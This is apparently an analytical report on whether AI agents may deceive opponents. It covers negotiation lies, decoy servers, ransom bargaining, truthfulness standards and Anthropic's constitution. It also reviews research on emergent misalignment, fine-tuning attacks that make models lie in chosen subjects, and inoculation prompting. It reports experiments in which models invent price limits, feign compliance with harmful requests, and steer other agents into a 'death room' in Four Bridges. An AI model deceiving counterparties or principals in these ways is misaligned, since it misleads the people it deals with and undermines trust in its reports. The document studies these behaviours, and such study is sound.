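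In another of their examples, an honest dealer offers a car at $32,000 and truthfully says that this is his lowest price. The buyer assumes he is bluffing, offers $26,000 and eventually leaves, feeling slighted. The researchers conclude that a chatbot that never lies can be worse for both sides than one that knows when it may lie. But the dealer ran into trouble because he named his limit first, in a market where nobody believes such statements. He could have opened at $35,000 and come down to $32,000 without saying anything false.

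The Next Web's *It might be unethical to force AI to tell us the truth* (2021) raises the worry that people would exploit a machine that couldn't lie. The same answer applies, since a ban on lies wouldn't stop the machine from keeping secret the lowest price it would accept.

### Does the excuse work for a machine?

Carnegie Mellon researchers imagine a dealer's chatbot that offers a car at $63,500 and falsely calls this the dealership's lowest price. They say that whether this is acceptable depends on whether people take a chatbot's price claims as loosely as a salesman's. People might trust the chatbot on every subject, including prices. It also gives none of the signals, such as looking away, that can warn a buyer not to take a human too literally. The researchers proposed surveys and simulated negotiations to find out what people expect, but their paper reports no results.

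The less informed agents in the grocery negotiations were too ready to believe what they were told, which gives some reason for doubt. They were language models, so the result doesn't settle how people respond, but AI agents will increasingly bargain with each other too.

Customs also differ between countries. The researchers hold that a lie about price may be acceptable in the United States but wrong in Scandinavia, where they believe bargainers are more likely to expect full disclosure. In China, they say, long-standing business partners may hardly haggle at all, while strangers in a street market haggle freely. They add that many people don't follow their country's custom. A human dealer learns local customs by growing up with them, but a purchasing agent that emails suppliers in ten countries would have to guess what each recipient expects. If it guessed wrong, a lie it treated as a harmless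 convention would be a fraud.

The paper models a chatbot whose lies raise a buyer's estimate of a product's value but eventually damage the firm's reputation. Suppose a buyer's estimate of a car's value depends half on the chatbot's figure and half on other sources, so inflating the figure by x dollars raises the estimate by 0.5x. Suppose also that the damage to its reputation costs the firm x²/2,000 dollars. Each extra dollar of exaggeration then brings in 50 cents and costs x/1,000 dollars, so exaggerating more raises the firm's profit until x reaches $500.

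Buyers who know this subtract $500 from the chatbot's estimate and value the car correctly, so the firm pays 500²/2,000 = $125 for a lie that fools nobody. If its chatbot alone became honest, buyers would still subtract $500 and undervalue the car by $250, leaving the firm $125 worse off. If buyers expected honesty and got it, the firm would save the $125. The model supports the view that a lone honest chatbot is at a disadvantage, but it also shows that this kind of lying wastes money when everyone understands it.

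The lie harms buyers who believe the chatbot's figure, because they overvalue the car by $250. Consent would excuse the lie only to buyers who had already allowed for it, and the chatbot can't easily tell who they are.

A firm could make the consent explicit by warning customers that its chatbot may say false things about its price limits. That consent would make the lies harmless, but it would also remove most of the reason for telling them, because a buyer who read the warning would ignore the claims. Few firms would therefore want to give the warning. A poker bluff still works when everybody has agreed to bluffing, because the opponent has to call or fold, and calling puts chips at risk. But a buyer who has agreed to be lied to about a price limit can disregard the claim without risking anything.

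### Lying to an attacker

An attacker hasn't agreed to be misled, so on Sissela Bok's view lying to him needs another justification. The usual one is self-defence. Grotius permits deception when it is the only way to save an innocent life, to secure something equally important, or to turn someone away from a terrible plan. If an AI agent can protect a hospital by refusing to answer an intruder's questions or by shutting off his access, this rule does not permit the agent to lie.

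Much of computer defence relies on deception that asserts nothing directly to the intruder. A decoy server, or honeypot, looks valuable but holds no real data and raises an alarm when someone opens it. Suppose a hospital has one server with patient records and some decoys. An intruder can't tell them apart and has one try. He gains 100 from opening the real server and loses 50 from opening a decoy, because the alarm exposes him.

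| Decoys | Chance of picking the real server | Intruder's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 25 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/4 | −12.5 |

An intruder who knows there are three decoys does best to stay away. The hospital could therefore announce that it runs three decoys without saying which machines they are. An intruder who then broke in would have accepted the risk of picking a decoy, so even a ban on all deception might allow the decoys. If the hospital keeps them secret, it deters fewer intruders but catches more. Either way, the decoys don't make the hospital's statements less believable, because it never told the intruder that they were real.

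Defenders can also plant false documents, such as a password file that leads nowhere, for an intruder to find. Grotius would not have called this a lie to the intruder. He argues that someone who overhears words meant for others must bear the consequences of misunderstanding them, and cites Flaccus, who deceived the enemy by spreading a false report that a Roman general had stormed their city. That rule would be too permissive for agents, because an agent could get around a ban on lying to an adversary by writing false messages to a colleague on a channel it knew the adversary was reading. Those messages would still be meant to cause a false belief, and the adversary would learn to distrust the agent's private messages as well as its public ones.

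Both sides of a conflict can also claim self-defence. Grotius lets a person use force to save his life from an enemy soldier even though the soldier has committed no crime by attacking, so two soldiers can each be defending themselves against the other. Governments usually describe their own wars as defensive. If agents could lie to anyone they considered an attacker, agents on both sides could lie, and the exception would cover most of the conflict it was supposed to limit.

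An agent may also misjudge who is attacking. An employee who opens a decoy by mistake will lose some time, but an agent that lies to him after mistaking him for an intruder may do him real harm. Grotius's conditions at least rule out lying to a supplier who drives a hard bargain, because no innocent life depends on the price of the parts and the agent can walk away.

### A ransom negotiation

The justifications conflict when an attacker starts to bargain. Say a criminal group has locked a hospital's files and demands $500,000 for the key. The hospital's agent falsely claims that the hospital can't raise more than $50,000 and that it has already restored most of its records from backups. The agent then promises to pay $50,000 within an hour of receiving a working key.

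The criminals chose to haggle, so they can hardly complain that a victim understated what it can afford. The claim about backups is a statement of fact that they may take seriously, so only self-defence could excuse it. It may pass Grotius's test if patients' lives depend on the files and the hospital can't get them back in time any other way.

Under Grotius's rule on pirates, the promise to pay wouldn't bind the hospital, because the criminals extracted it by unjust fear. It might bind an insurer that came forward to pay on the hospital's behalf, so an agent acting for both would need to know whose promise it was making.

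Whether the hospital should still keep its word depends on the consequences of breaking it. If hospitals often took the key and didn't pay, criminals would demand payment first, and later victims would have no safe way to recover their files. Peacemakers argue similarly for keeping promises to an enemy, because doing so keeps future agreements possible. But if criminals couldn't trust any victim to pay, extortion would be less profitable and some of them might give it up. Preserving future agreements is therefore a strong reason to keep a promise that helps end a war, but a weak reason to pay a ransom that would fund another attack.

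## What would AI truthfulness standards forbid?

The law of war lets an army announce a false invasion date, and bargaining custom tolerates some false claims about price limits. Under the standard that Evans and colleagues proposed in 2021, an AI agent would need a special exemption to do either. The standard covers an AI system's statements regardless of who hears them. Evans and colleagues wrote it mainly for conversations between AI systems and people, but they expect similarly high standards to be useful when AI systems talk to each other.

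### Negligent falsehoods

Laws against falsehoods often require that the speaker intended to deceive, that the falsehood did harm, or both. Evans and colleagues propose a standard that uses neither test and judges only the statement. If the standard depended on intent, a developer who wanted a system that could lie freely might build one so opaque that nobody could tell what it believed. Harm is hard to establish because an investigator has to trace events well beyond the statement, and some victims never learn that anyone deceived them.

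Evans and colleagues would penalise only "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. A rule against every false statement would be unfair, since neither an AI system nor its judges always know what is true. The acceptable risk of falsehood depends on the subject and on how confidently the system speaks, so a claim that is probably true can still break the rule if the system presents it as certain. To decide what was feasible, the judges would consider the information the system had, how well AI systems of the time understood the topic, and the field's standards of evidence. They would ignore why the system made the statement.

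Suppose the purchasing agent claims to have a rival quotation of $80 when its inbox contains none. The claim is negligent, whatever the agent wanted or believed. If an outsider had sent it a convincing forgery, the agent would have had good reason to make the claim and would not have broken the standard. But if the agent's own manager had invented the quotation and passed it on, the firm would be responsible, because Evans and colleagues treat a principal who gives its system misleading information much like one who tells it to lie.

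The standard also covers firms that divide their work among several systems. Evans and colleagues imagine a spokesperson who sincerely repeats something that other staff at her company know to be false. She is honest, but the company has arguably lied. Similarly, a supplier's sales agent might promise stock that the supplier's warehouse system had already recorded as sold. The supplier would be accountable for the false promise if its systems together could clearly have avoided it.

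Truthfulness standards are aimed mainly at falsehoods that a system selects because they work, as a sales program might if its training rewarded sales and ignored accuracy. The bargaining agents that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained for profit may be an early example, since their honesty scores fell although nothing in the training rewarded deception. A rule that depended on intent would be hard to apply to such systems.

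### Why AI might face a stricter rule than people

People lie less than they could, partly because of the law, social disapproval and the difficulty of paying others to lie. Evans and colleagues argue that all three restraints are weaker for AI. Laws that depend on a speaker's intentions are hard to apply to a program. Social disapproval may not deter a program, and the people who deployed it can say they never told it to lie. Someone who uses a program to lie also doesn't need employees who might blow the whistle. The program could lie to the people who know least about a subject while telling the truth to experts who might expose it.

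A strict rule may also have fewer drawbacks for AI than for people. AI systems might eventually make fewer mistakes than experts, and developers might build systems that wouldn't lie even if their principals told them to. Recording everything an AI system says is easier and less intrusive than recording everything a person says. People also need some freedom to lie, for example to protect their privacy, and Evans and colleagues think the equivalent freedom matters less for AI systems.

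The case for a special rule is stronger in war, where the ordinary restraints on lying are weakest. An enemy can't sue for fraud and already disapproves of the other side. But enforcing the rule requires recorded messages and a judge both sides accept, and an army would be unlikely to hand its agents' messages to a neutral body while the fighting continued. A marketplace where companies' agents trade could require recording and an agreed judge as conditions of entry. Evans and colleagues suggest something similar for app stores and other platforms whose owners control who takes part.

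### Useful falsehoods

Some false statements do no harm because the audience knows they are false. An AI system telling a story can say beforehand that it is fiction, and Evans and colleagues would then judge its sentences in that context. The system couldn't use that caveat to excuse a false claim it made the next week. The same reasoning could apply to a program playing Liar's Poker, because the game makes clear what a bid means. A purchasing agent's caveat about its price limit would not excuse a false claim about another supplier.

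Other falsehoods work only if the listener believes them. They can protect a whistleblower's identity or a commercial secret, help an undercover police officer, or stop a disturbed patient from harming someone. In most of these cases, Evans and colleagues would let the system refuse to comment. It has to refuse consistently, because an agent that declines only when it has something to hide reveals the answer by declining. They also suggest extending customs against prying to AI systems, perhaps by law. An employer who wouldn't ask about an employee's private life then wouldn't ask the employee's AI assistant either, but an enemy would have no reason to observe such customs.

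An AI system can't work undercover just by refusing to answer questions, so Evans and colleagues would consider tightly controlled exceptions, such as letting the police use an untruthful system under a court order. Regulators could write the exceptions in from the start, or apply the rule everywhere and add exceptions only when careful study showed they did more good than harm. Systems might also have to be truthful about the broad circumstances in which they would state falsehoods. This is usually called meta-honesty, which Evans and colleagues credit to a 2018 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk.

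A government could use the same approach for its military agents by announcing that they may give false information about troop positions and invasion dates, but not about truces, surrenders, medical transport or their authority to sign an agreement. The government would lose little by announcing this, because an enemy already expects false invasion dates. The rule would resemble the line between ruses and perfidy, but it would also forbid the ceasefire email with malware attached, which Article 37 might not cover because nobody dies.

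The police example depends on a judge who doesn't work for the police. In a war, the government that wants to tell the lie would also decide which lies to exempt, and it would be most tempted to add an exception when it was losing. The enemy would need a way to check that the agents kept to the announced limits.

### What a truthful agent could still do to an opponent

An agent could obey this standard and still be a dangerous opponent. Evans and colleagues point out that a truthful system could betray its partner in a prisoner's dilemma, since that requires no false statement, and could steal money by hacking bank accounts. A truthful military agent could attack without warning and surround its guns with decoys. A truthful purchasing agent could keep its $100 limit secret, open with a bid of $50 and walk away from a fair offer.

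It could also write "I have been talking to other suppliers this week" after all of them had turned it down. Evans and colleagues would like AI systems to avoid misleading truths. They call a system "broadly truthful" if it does so and is also clear and open about what it doesn't know. They don't make broad truthfulness the standard because the idea is too vague to enforce.

They propose a partial remedy called truthfulness amplification, in which the listener asks follow-up questions. The sales agent could ask, "Do any of those suppliers have an offer open to you now?" The purchasing agent would have to say no or decline to answer. A listener could also ask whether an independent auditor would judge the last three minutes of the conversation misleading. If the auditor had a public record of similar judgements, a false answer would be as easy to identify as any other falsehood.

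Evans and colleagues hope that most systems would answer such questions because a refusal would look suspicious. But refusals are normal between opponents, and a bargainer who never discusses other offers reveals little by declining to discuss a particular one. So asking works better for a customer dealing with a shop's assistant than for one side in a negotiation, though a wary sales agent could still ignore any hint that the buyer wouldn't confirm.

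The standard might be stricter about promises. Evans and colleagues suggest counting a commitment as false if the speaker doesn't keep it, unless something substantial and unpredictable happens. An agent that sincerely promised a ceasefire and attacked after its position improved would break this rule, because anyone can foresee that the balance of a war may shift. Cicero, the Diplomacy program that recalculated its plans after making promises, would probably have broken it too.

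The same rule would forbid empty threats if threats counted as commitments. In the simulated nuclear crises, GPT-5.2 repeatedly threatened stronger action than it took. Forbidding this would make an agent's warnings more believable, but it would also remove an easy way to deter attacks, and an agent that had threatened too much might escalate to avoid having made a false statement. It would be safer to treat broken promises of peace as falsehoods but allow abandoned threats. Opponents would learn less from the agent's threats, but it could always back down without breaking the rule.

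Testing an agent's average truthfulness would also not protect an opponent against a single well-chosen lie. Evans and colleagues describe a system that gives a probability of 90% to ten statements, nine of them clearly true and one clearly false. Its estimates are accurate on average, but it badly misleads the listener about the false statement, which it could choose strategically. They compare it to a person who is scrupulously truthful until a lie really matters. Similarly, an agent that had reported accurately on a hundred minor troop movements would be well placed to deceive an opponent about an invasion.

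### Where the deception might go instead

A ban on falsehoods could leave people worse off if it made them trust AI systems more while the systems switched to other ways of misleading them. Suppose a sales agent lowers its price by $10 whenever it believes that the purchasing agent has another offer. Without the ban, every purchasing agent without an offer claims to have one, and the sales agent believes one claim in five. It loses an average of 0.2 × $10 = $2 per negotiation.

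Under the standard, the purchasing agents can't make the false claim, but half of them mislead with a true statement instead. The sales agent knows that AI agents can't state falsehoods, so it is less guarded and believes the misleading implication half the time. Its average loss is now 0.5 × 0.5 × $10 = $2.50, even though there is half as much deception. The standard would help the sales agent only if it believed such implications less than 40% of the time. At 40%, its average loss would be 0.5 × 0.4 × $10 = $2, the same as without the standard.

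Models may already tend to mislead without lying. Most of the deception in the Among Us games and the grocery negotiations involved no outright lies. A ban on falsehoods would have changed little in either experiment, though it might have made listeners more trusting.

Several agents could also deceive someone together without any of them making a false statement. The purchasing agent might say truthfully that it had asked another supplier for a price by Friday, and on Friday the manufacturer's logistics agent might ask how soon the sales agent's firm could collect some unwanted packaging "if we change suppliers". The sales agent might wrongly conclude that the rival had made an offer. A judge who examined one sentence at a time would find nothing wrong. To catch the deception, the judge would have to consider what the messages together led the sales agent to believe, which the standard leaves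 out by design.

Penalties raise a similar problem, because Evans and colleagues would make them increase sharply with how obviously false a statement is. If the purchasing agent claimed to have an offer at $20, the supplier would not believe it, because its own limit is $70. The claim of $80 is less obviously false and more likely to cost the supplier money. A system that tried to minimise its penalties would learn to prefer plausible falsehoods to absurd ones, which would be worse for anyone bargaining with it.

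A penalty that ignores what a lie is worth will also be too small for some deals and too large for others. Suppose judges catch one negligent falsehood in ten. A $1,000 fine then costs a liar $100 on average, which deters a lie that would save $5 on a batch of parts but not one that would save $1 million on a factory. To deter the second lie, the fine would have to exceed $10 million. But suppose a careful agent makes a negligent mistake in one purchase out of 10,000. A $10 million fine would cost it an average of $100 per purchase (10,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10), more than three times the $30 that the manufacturer and supplier could share from their deal, so nobody would use the agent to buy parts.

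Tying the fine to the size of the deal would correct the mismatch between the two, but it would bring back some of the work of estimating harm that the standard avoids. Evans and colleagues allow for such changes. They would let standards differ between industries and expect that later versions might take account of harm and motive.

Somebody also has to decide what is true. Evans and colleagues worry that a political group could capture the judging body and use it for censorship. They suggest having several judging bodies and letting AI systems state unpopular views with suitable caveats. Companies can agree on an arbitrator before they trade, but governments at war may disagree about who fired first or who owns the territory, and each would want a judge that accepted its account. A standard between enemies would therefore work best for narrow facts that both can check later, such as whether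 an agent had authority to sign an agreement.

### A rule that a developer sets for itself

Developers can require honesty of their own systems without waiting for a common standard. The AI company Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on *Claude's Constitution*, a document that sets out the values and behaviour it wants from them. In the new version published in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with". This rules out even white lies, such as pretending to like a gift, but Claude may still withhold information.

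The word "anyone" covers opponents as well as customers, and the honesty section makes no exception for attackers or wartime enemies. Askell and Carlsmith define deception as trying to create false beliefs that people haven't agreed to and wouldn't agree to if they understood the situation. Poker players have agreed to be bluffed, but an intruder in a hospital's network hasn't agreed to be lied to, so a direct lie to him would count as deception even if it protected patients.

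Much of the detailed wording is about users, the people who talk to Claude through an app or other product. The ban on technically true but misleading statements refers to false impressions in "the user's mind", and the duty to volunteer helpful information is owed to users. Companies that build products on Claude may not tell it to give users false information that could deceive them. A supplier's sales agent isn't a user. The general rule against lying and deceiving protects it, but it's unclear whether all the other rules do.

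Honesty isn't one of the document's hard constraints, the few things Claude must never do, but Askell and Carlsmith want it to work almost like one. The words "basically never" and "almost" leave room for exceptions, perhaps for a lie that would save a life, but the document doesn't define their limits. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, but they accept that firm rules make more sense when their absence would give people a reason to manipulate the model. This applies well to dealing with adversaries, because a principal who wanted Claude to lie to a supplier could claim that the supplier was a fraudster, and Claude would often have no way to check.

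### Negotiators and hostile agents

In the document, Askell and Carlsmith say that when Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate toward the other party without representing that party's interests. A purchasing agent built on Claude could therefore refuse to discuss its limit and press for the lowest price, but it couldn't invent the $80 quotation. If its principal told it to, it should normally refuse, because the document ranks ethics, including honesty, above helpfulness.

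The other party may be another AI agent. Under the constitution, Claude should be courteous to it if it is courteous in return, but may treat it with suspicion if it is adversarial or shows ill intent. Claude doesn't have to follow the agent's instructions and should treat them as information about the agent. This would help against prompt injection, which worked so well in the negotiation contest.

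Suspecting another agent doesn't give an AI permission to lie to it. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to keep the same core values with AI agents as with people in the same role, while allowing for relevant differences between the two. An agent that suspects its counterpart could stop believing it, ask for proof or end the conversation. Their document doesn't specify whether a proven attack would change what Claude may say.

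The rule is this strict partly because Claude talks to so many people. A lie that seems justified in one conversation can make people trust Claude less in all the others. Suppose the purchasing agent gained $5 by inventing a quotation, and 10,000 other suppliers heard about it and each spent an extra dollar checking what Claude-based agents told them. The lie would cost $10,000. Because the manufacturer would keep the $5 while other people paid nearly all the cost, it makes sense for the developer to set the rule instead of leaving it to each principal.

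That argument is weaker for a lie that nobody will discover, or one that outsiders would consider fair, such as a lie to a kidnapper. It also assumes that people judge all copies of Claude together. If they blamed the manufacturer instead, the manufacturer would suffer more of the harm and have more reason to behave well on its own.

Like Evans and colleagues, Askell and Carlsmith exempt performative assertions, such as a persuasive essay or a role a user has requested. The exemption would seldom cover a false claim about a price limit, because the supplier, not just the principal, would have to understand the claim as a performance.

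On a plain reading, the two sets of rules treat the cases in this report as follows.

| Act | Evans and colleagues | Askell and Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing an $80 quotation | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Hinting at another offer with a true statement | Allowed | Forbidden if it is an attempt to deceive |
| Refusing to discuss a price limit | Allowed | Allowed |
| Bluffing with a bet in poker | Allowed | Allowed |
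| Running a decoy server | Allowed | Unclear |
| Telling an enemy a false invasion date | Forbidden without an exemption | Forbidden |

It is unclear whether the document forbids a decoy server. Under the document, Claude can deceive through actions, but the honesty principles apply only to Claude's own assertions. A decoy asserts nothing, yet it works by creating a false belief that the intruder wouldn't agree to.

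### Helping someone else to lie

Askell and Carlsmith use the rules on avoiding harm, not the honesty rules, to decide whether Claude may help a person who wants to deceive. Under those rules, Claude considers how likely and serious the damage is, whether the people affected have consented, and how directly Claude causes it. Claude may be allowed to research manipulation tactics or build deceptive scenarios for safety tests, but not to help someone manipulate another person into self-harm.

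Whether Claude makes a false claim itself or drafts one for someone else matters for the supplier's sales agent, even though that agent receives the same email either way. If Claude is the purchasing agent and falsely writes that it has an $80 quotation, it breaks the honesty rules. If the manufacturer's manager asks Claude to draft the message and then sends it himself, Claude has asserted nothing itself, and the question is how much harm the message might do. The distinction is easier to defend for a hospital, where Claude could help staff plan decoys against an intruder but might not be free to lie to the intruder itself.

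Anthropic also restricts its customers. In its usage policy taking effect on 12 November 2026, a new section on political and commercial deceptive operations bans fake reviews, fake news sites and bots that pose as people, according to Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal*. Anthropic had found that a French advertising company, LKM Company, had used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about twenty languages for some 70 fake news sites. A rule about Claude's own honesty would not have settled whether it should write those articles, since the sites, not Claude, were making the claims to readers.

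Anthropic may also give Claude more specific guidelines on subjects such as cybersecurity. According to *Claude's new constitution*, these should never conflict with the constitution as a whole, so a guideline that let Claude lie freely to suspected hackers would be hard to reconcile with it. But the constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and Askell and Carlsmith note that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A government that used a specialised model for military planning couldn't cite the constitution as proof that its agent would be honest.

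### Do the models behave this way?

In Zhu and colleagues' bargaining experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied in about a third of negotiations. But Anthropic released that model before it published the January 2026 constitution, so the result doesn't test that constitution.

In the grocery experiments, the seller that lied about its lowest price for a loaf of bread was Claude Opus 4.7, released after the constitution. The buyer couldn't see the seller's limit and had no obvious reason to treat the claim as performance. On a plain reading, the seller broke the rule about honesty toward the other party in a negotiation.

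Anthropic could reply that the seller was playing a role. The researchers had told it to act as a shopkeeper, there was no bread, and the buyer was another copy of the same model. If both copies treated the exchange as fiction, the seller's claim was no more a lie than an actor's line. Most of the evidence about how models bargain has this weakness, because the models may guess that the experiment isn't real. But a purchasing agent at work also receives a role, a limit and an instruction to get a good price, so a model that takes these as permission to make false claims in an experiment may do the same with a real supplier.

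Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that training is imperfect and that Claude may not always live up to the document. Anthropic promises that its system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, will be open about the differences. An opponent would learn more from how often the model lied in negotiations it had good reason to think were real, reported along with what the other side knew about the rules, than from an average over all its conversations. Most of those conversations give the model little reason to lie.

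## Does permission to deceive opponents spread to other dealings?

Training a model to deceive opponents may make it more willing to deceive its own principal. If a developer lets an agent deceive only adversaries, the agent also has to judge who is one, and it may make a mistake, be tricked, or call someone an adversary because lying to them would benefit it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

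In 2025 researchers found that training a language model in one bad habit can change its behaviour generally, an effect they call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original experiment, in which researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers to a set of open-ended questions were misaligned, and 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

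Training a model on faulty material in one subject can also make it less honest. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small open models on insecure code, wrong mathematics or wrong medical advice. They tested the models on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, for example when a prompt asks it to reassure customers about a product it knows to be harmful. On one part of the benchmark, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 55.1 for honesty after training on correct medical answers and 38.0 after training on wrong ones. Wrong mathematics lowered the score from 56.9 to 34.3.

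Some of the other results were weaker. Training on wrong mathematics didn't reduce honesty on another part of MASK. On a separate benchmark of deceptive behaviour, the model trained on the worst insecure code deceived in 26.8% of cases, compared with 26.9% for the original model. When wrong medical answers made up 1% of otherwise ordinary training data, the honesty score fell by 25% in one model and 8% in another.

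A model trained to bluff might learn to deceive only opponents, since a bluff harms an opponent, whereas wrong medical advice harms the user the model is supposed to help. But emergent misalignment doesn't seem to require harmful examples. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced it by training GPT-4.1 to express odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos.

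Models can also confine deception to one subject if they are trained to answer accurately in others. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,500 questions from five subjects, with false answers in one subject and accurate answers in the other four. GPT-4o then gave false answers to 65% of new questions in the chosen subject and 3% of questions in the others. The gap was similarly wide in the three other models they tested.

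In a second experiment, they trained models on 100 false trivia answers without the accurate ones, and the models became more offensive on unrelated subjects. GPT-4o's average toxicity score (from 0 to 1) rose from 0.18 to 0.26, counting only the worst of ten answers to each prompt. The researchers didn't run this test on the models that had also seen accurate answers, so it's unclear whether mixing in honest examples would have prevented the change.

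### Telling the model that it has permission

A developer could also tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is expected, which Tan and colleagues call inoculation prompting. In one demonstration, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere.

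The same method reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three sets of training data, including the insecure code and the odd tastes. When tested without the line, the models gave far fewer misaligned answers than models trained without it, though they kept the narrow habit. An instruction that mentioned coding but not the errors didn't help.

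Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found that an instruction protects better if it strongly brings out the unwanted behaviour before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation instructions often failed to do this, possibly because the model refused harmful requests before training. Bluffing may be easier to inoculate against, since many models already bluff when they bargain.

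A developer could tell an agent during negotiation training that both sides may bluff, and hope that it stays honest elsewhere. The evidence so far suggests this would work only partly, because the agent can start bluffing again when it is given the same instruction.

Dubiński and colleagues tested a case close to permitted lying. They trained two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B, to give confident wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to answer them wrongly "as if playing a game" and to be accurate and helpful about everything else. Before training, neither model gave any misaligned answers to open-ended questions, even with the instruction present. After each model was trained on wrong answers written by the other, DeepSeek gave misaligned answers to the open-ended questions 18.4% of the time when the instruction was present, and Qwen 16.1%, although the instruction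 told them to answer those questions normally.

Training a model on wrong answers it had written itself cut the rate to 2.1% for DeepSeek but only to 15.1% for Qwen. Including the reasoning behind the answers also lowered the rate, to 3.1% for DeepSeek in one version of the experiment.

Anthropic's researchers reported that inoculation prompting cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in training close to that of the company's real products. But Dubiński and colleagues point out that the researchers measured this without the training instruction. That is the right test for an agent that will never see the instruction again, but an agent with permission to bluff suppliers would see a similar instruction every day, often in the same session in which it reports to its manager. The manufacturer would need to know whether those reports stayed accurate while the permission was in force.

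Other instructions can also bring the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The training gave it a hidden tendency to claim to be Hitler, and afterwards even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", sometimes brought the claim back. A later paper, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), found that prompts brought back more of the behaviour if they produced internal states similar to those from the training instruction. This similarity predicted the effect better than similarity in wording did, so a developer might use it to find risky prompts before releasing an agent.

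Adjusting the training process may not be enough to avoid the problem. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules but found no strong example of one that taught a narrow task equally well while causing less misalignment outside that task.

### What happens after training on bluffing games?

No published study seems to have trained a model on bluffing games and then tested its honesty elsewhere. *PokerBench* (2025) describes a language model trained on poker, but reports only how well it plays. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) discusses the risk that people could use poker agents to gamble for real money, but not whether the agents become less honest. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained bargaining agents to maximize profit, and the agents became less honest, but the researchers tested this only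 in more bargaining.

A useful experiment would train one copy of a model on poker, where players can bluff without making false statements, a second on bargaining with false claims, and a third on the same bargaining with honest claims only. It would then have each copy report to its principal on a job that had gone badly, with and without a reminder that it was allowed to bluff. If only the second copy misreported, training on false claims would be the likely cause. If the third copy also misreported, the cause would more likely be the pressure to get a good price.

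Some researchers expect little spread. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025), which describes a language model trained to play the party game Werewolf, argues that bluffing in a game is fundamentally different from deception in the real world and should stay within games. The paper presents this as a principle and doesn't describe testing it.

Everyday experience partly supports the view. Many people bluff at cards but keep honest accounts at work. They know when the game has ended, and the other players would object if someone lied about the score. Vaugrante and colleagues' results suggest that models can learn a similar boundary. But a poker player has a lifetime of honest dealings to draw on, whereas a developer might train an agent on thousands of bluffs in a short time, with few examples of where to stop.

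The worry hardly applies to programs that only play games. Solly, the Liar's Poker program that Dewey and colleagues trained against itself, has no manager or customers to mislead. The survey *AI Deception* separates such special-use systems from general-purpose models and considers deception especially likely to emerge in systems trained to win social games. But a program that only plays a game has little opportunity to deceive anyone outside it. The risk is greater when a developer trains one model to bargain, write reports and advise patients.

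Models that deceive attackers provide some indirect evidence. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) tested more than 80 models with requests for harmful information. The models could refuse, comply, or pretend to comply by giving a deliberately wrong answer, such as a recipe with invented chemicals. Many often pretended. The researchers found no relationship between how often models did this and how often they lied on MASK, an honesty benchmark.

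So a model that lies to people it considers malicious doesn't necessarily lie to everyone else. But the comparison covers only existing models and doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained one to lie to attackers. The researchers advise against such training because the habit might spread to other areas or cause emergent misalignment.

### Deception without instruction in Four Bridges

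Agents may also treat others as opponents without being told to. Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Four Bridges*, a game in which four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food and one is the "death room". An agent alone in a food room scores 2 points, two agents sharing one score 1 each, and three or more score nothing. An agent in the death room loses 1 point. One agent knows which room is the death room, and the others don't know that anyone does.

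If the informed agent warned everyone and they spread out as well as possible, two would each have a room to themselves and two would share, for an average score of 1.5. If one agent entered the death room instead, the other three could score 2 each. The informed agent therefore gains about 0.5 by keeping quiet, while the victim loses about 2.5.

Casey and colleagues put each of eight models in the informed role 49 times. The informed agent deceived the others in 73% of all runs. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Stronger models in the same family were not more honest. The researchers count silence that leaves the others uninformed as deception, so these rates are higher than they would be under this report's definition. The two Claude models usually went further than silence and proposed the death room to another agent, Opus 5 in 90%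 of its runs and Fable 5 in 82%.

A ban on lies would have made almost no difference, since only one of the 392 runs was classified as containing a false statement about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge. The prompt asked each agent to maximise its score and called the informed agent's knowledge secret. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that a model that treats the setting as a game may deceive more readily than it would at work.

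In a second version, the researchers told all four agents that one of them knew the death room, without saying who. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate went from 90% to zero and Opus 5's from 100% to 18%, while Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 still deceived often. The researchers think this happened because the other agents pressed the informed one to identify itself. It then had to tell the truth or lie outright. False statements became more common, appearing in 42 runs, and in 39 of these the agent denied knowing the room.

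Honest warnings also worked better when the other agents knew that somebody was informed. At least one agent entered the death room in only 1 of 229 honest runs, compared with 88% of honest runs in the original game, where agents entered partly because they doubted the warning. Telling the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal had much less effect, and substantially changed only Opus 5's behaviour.

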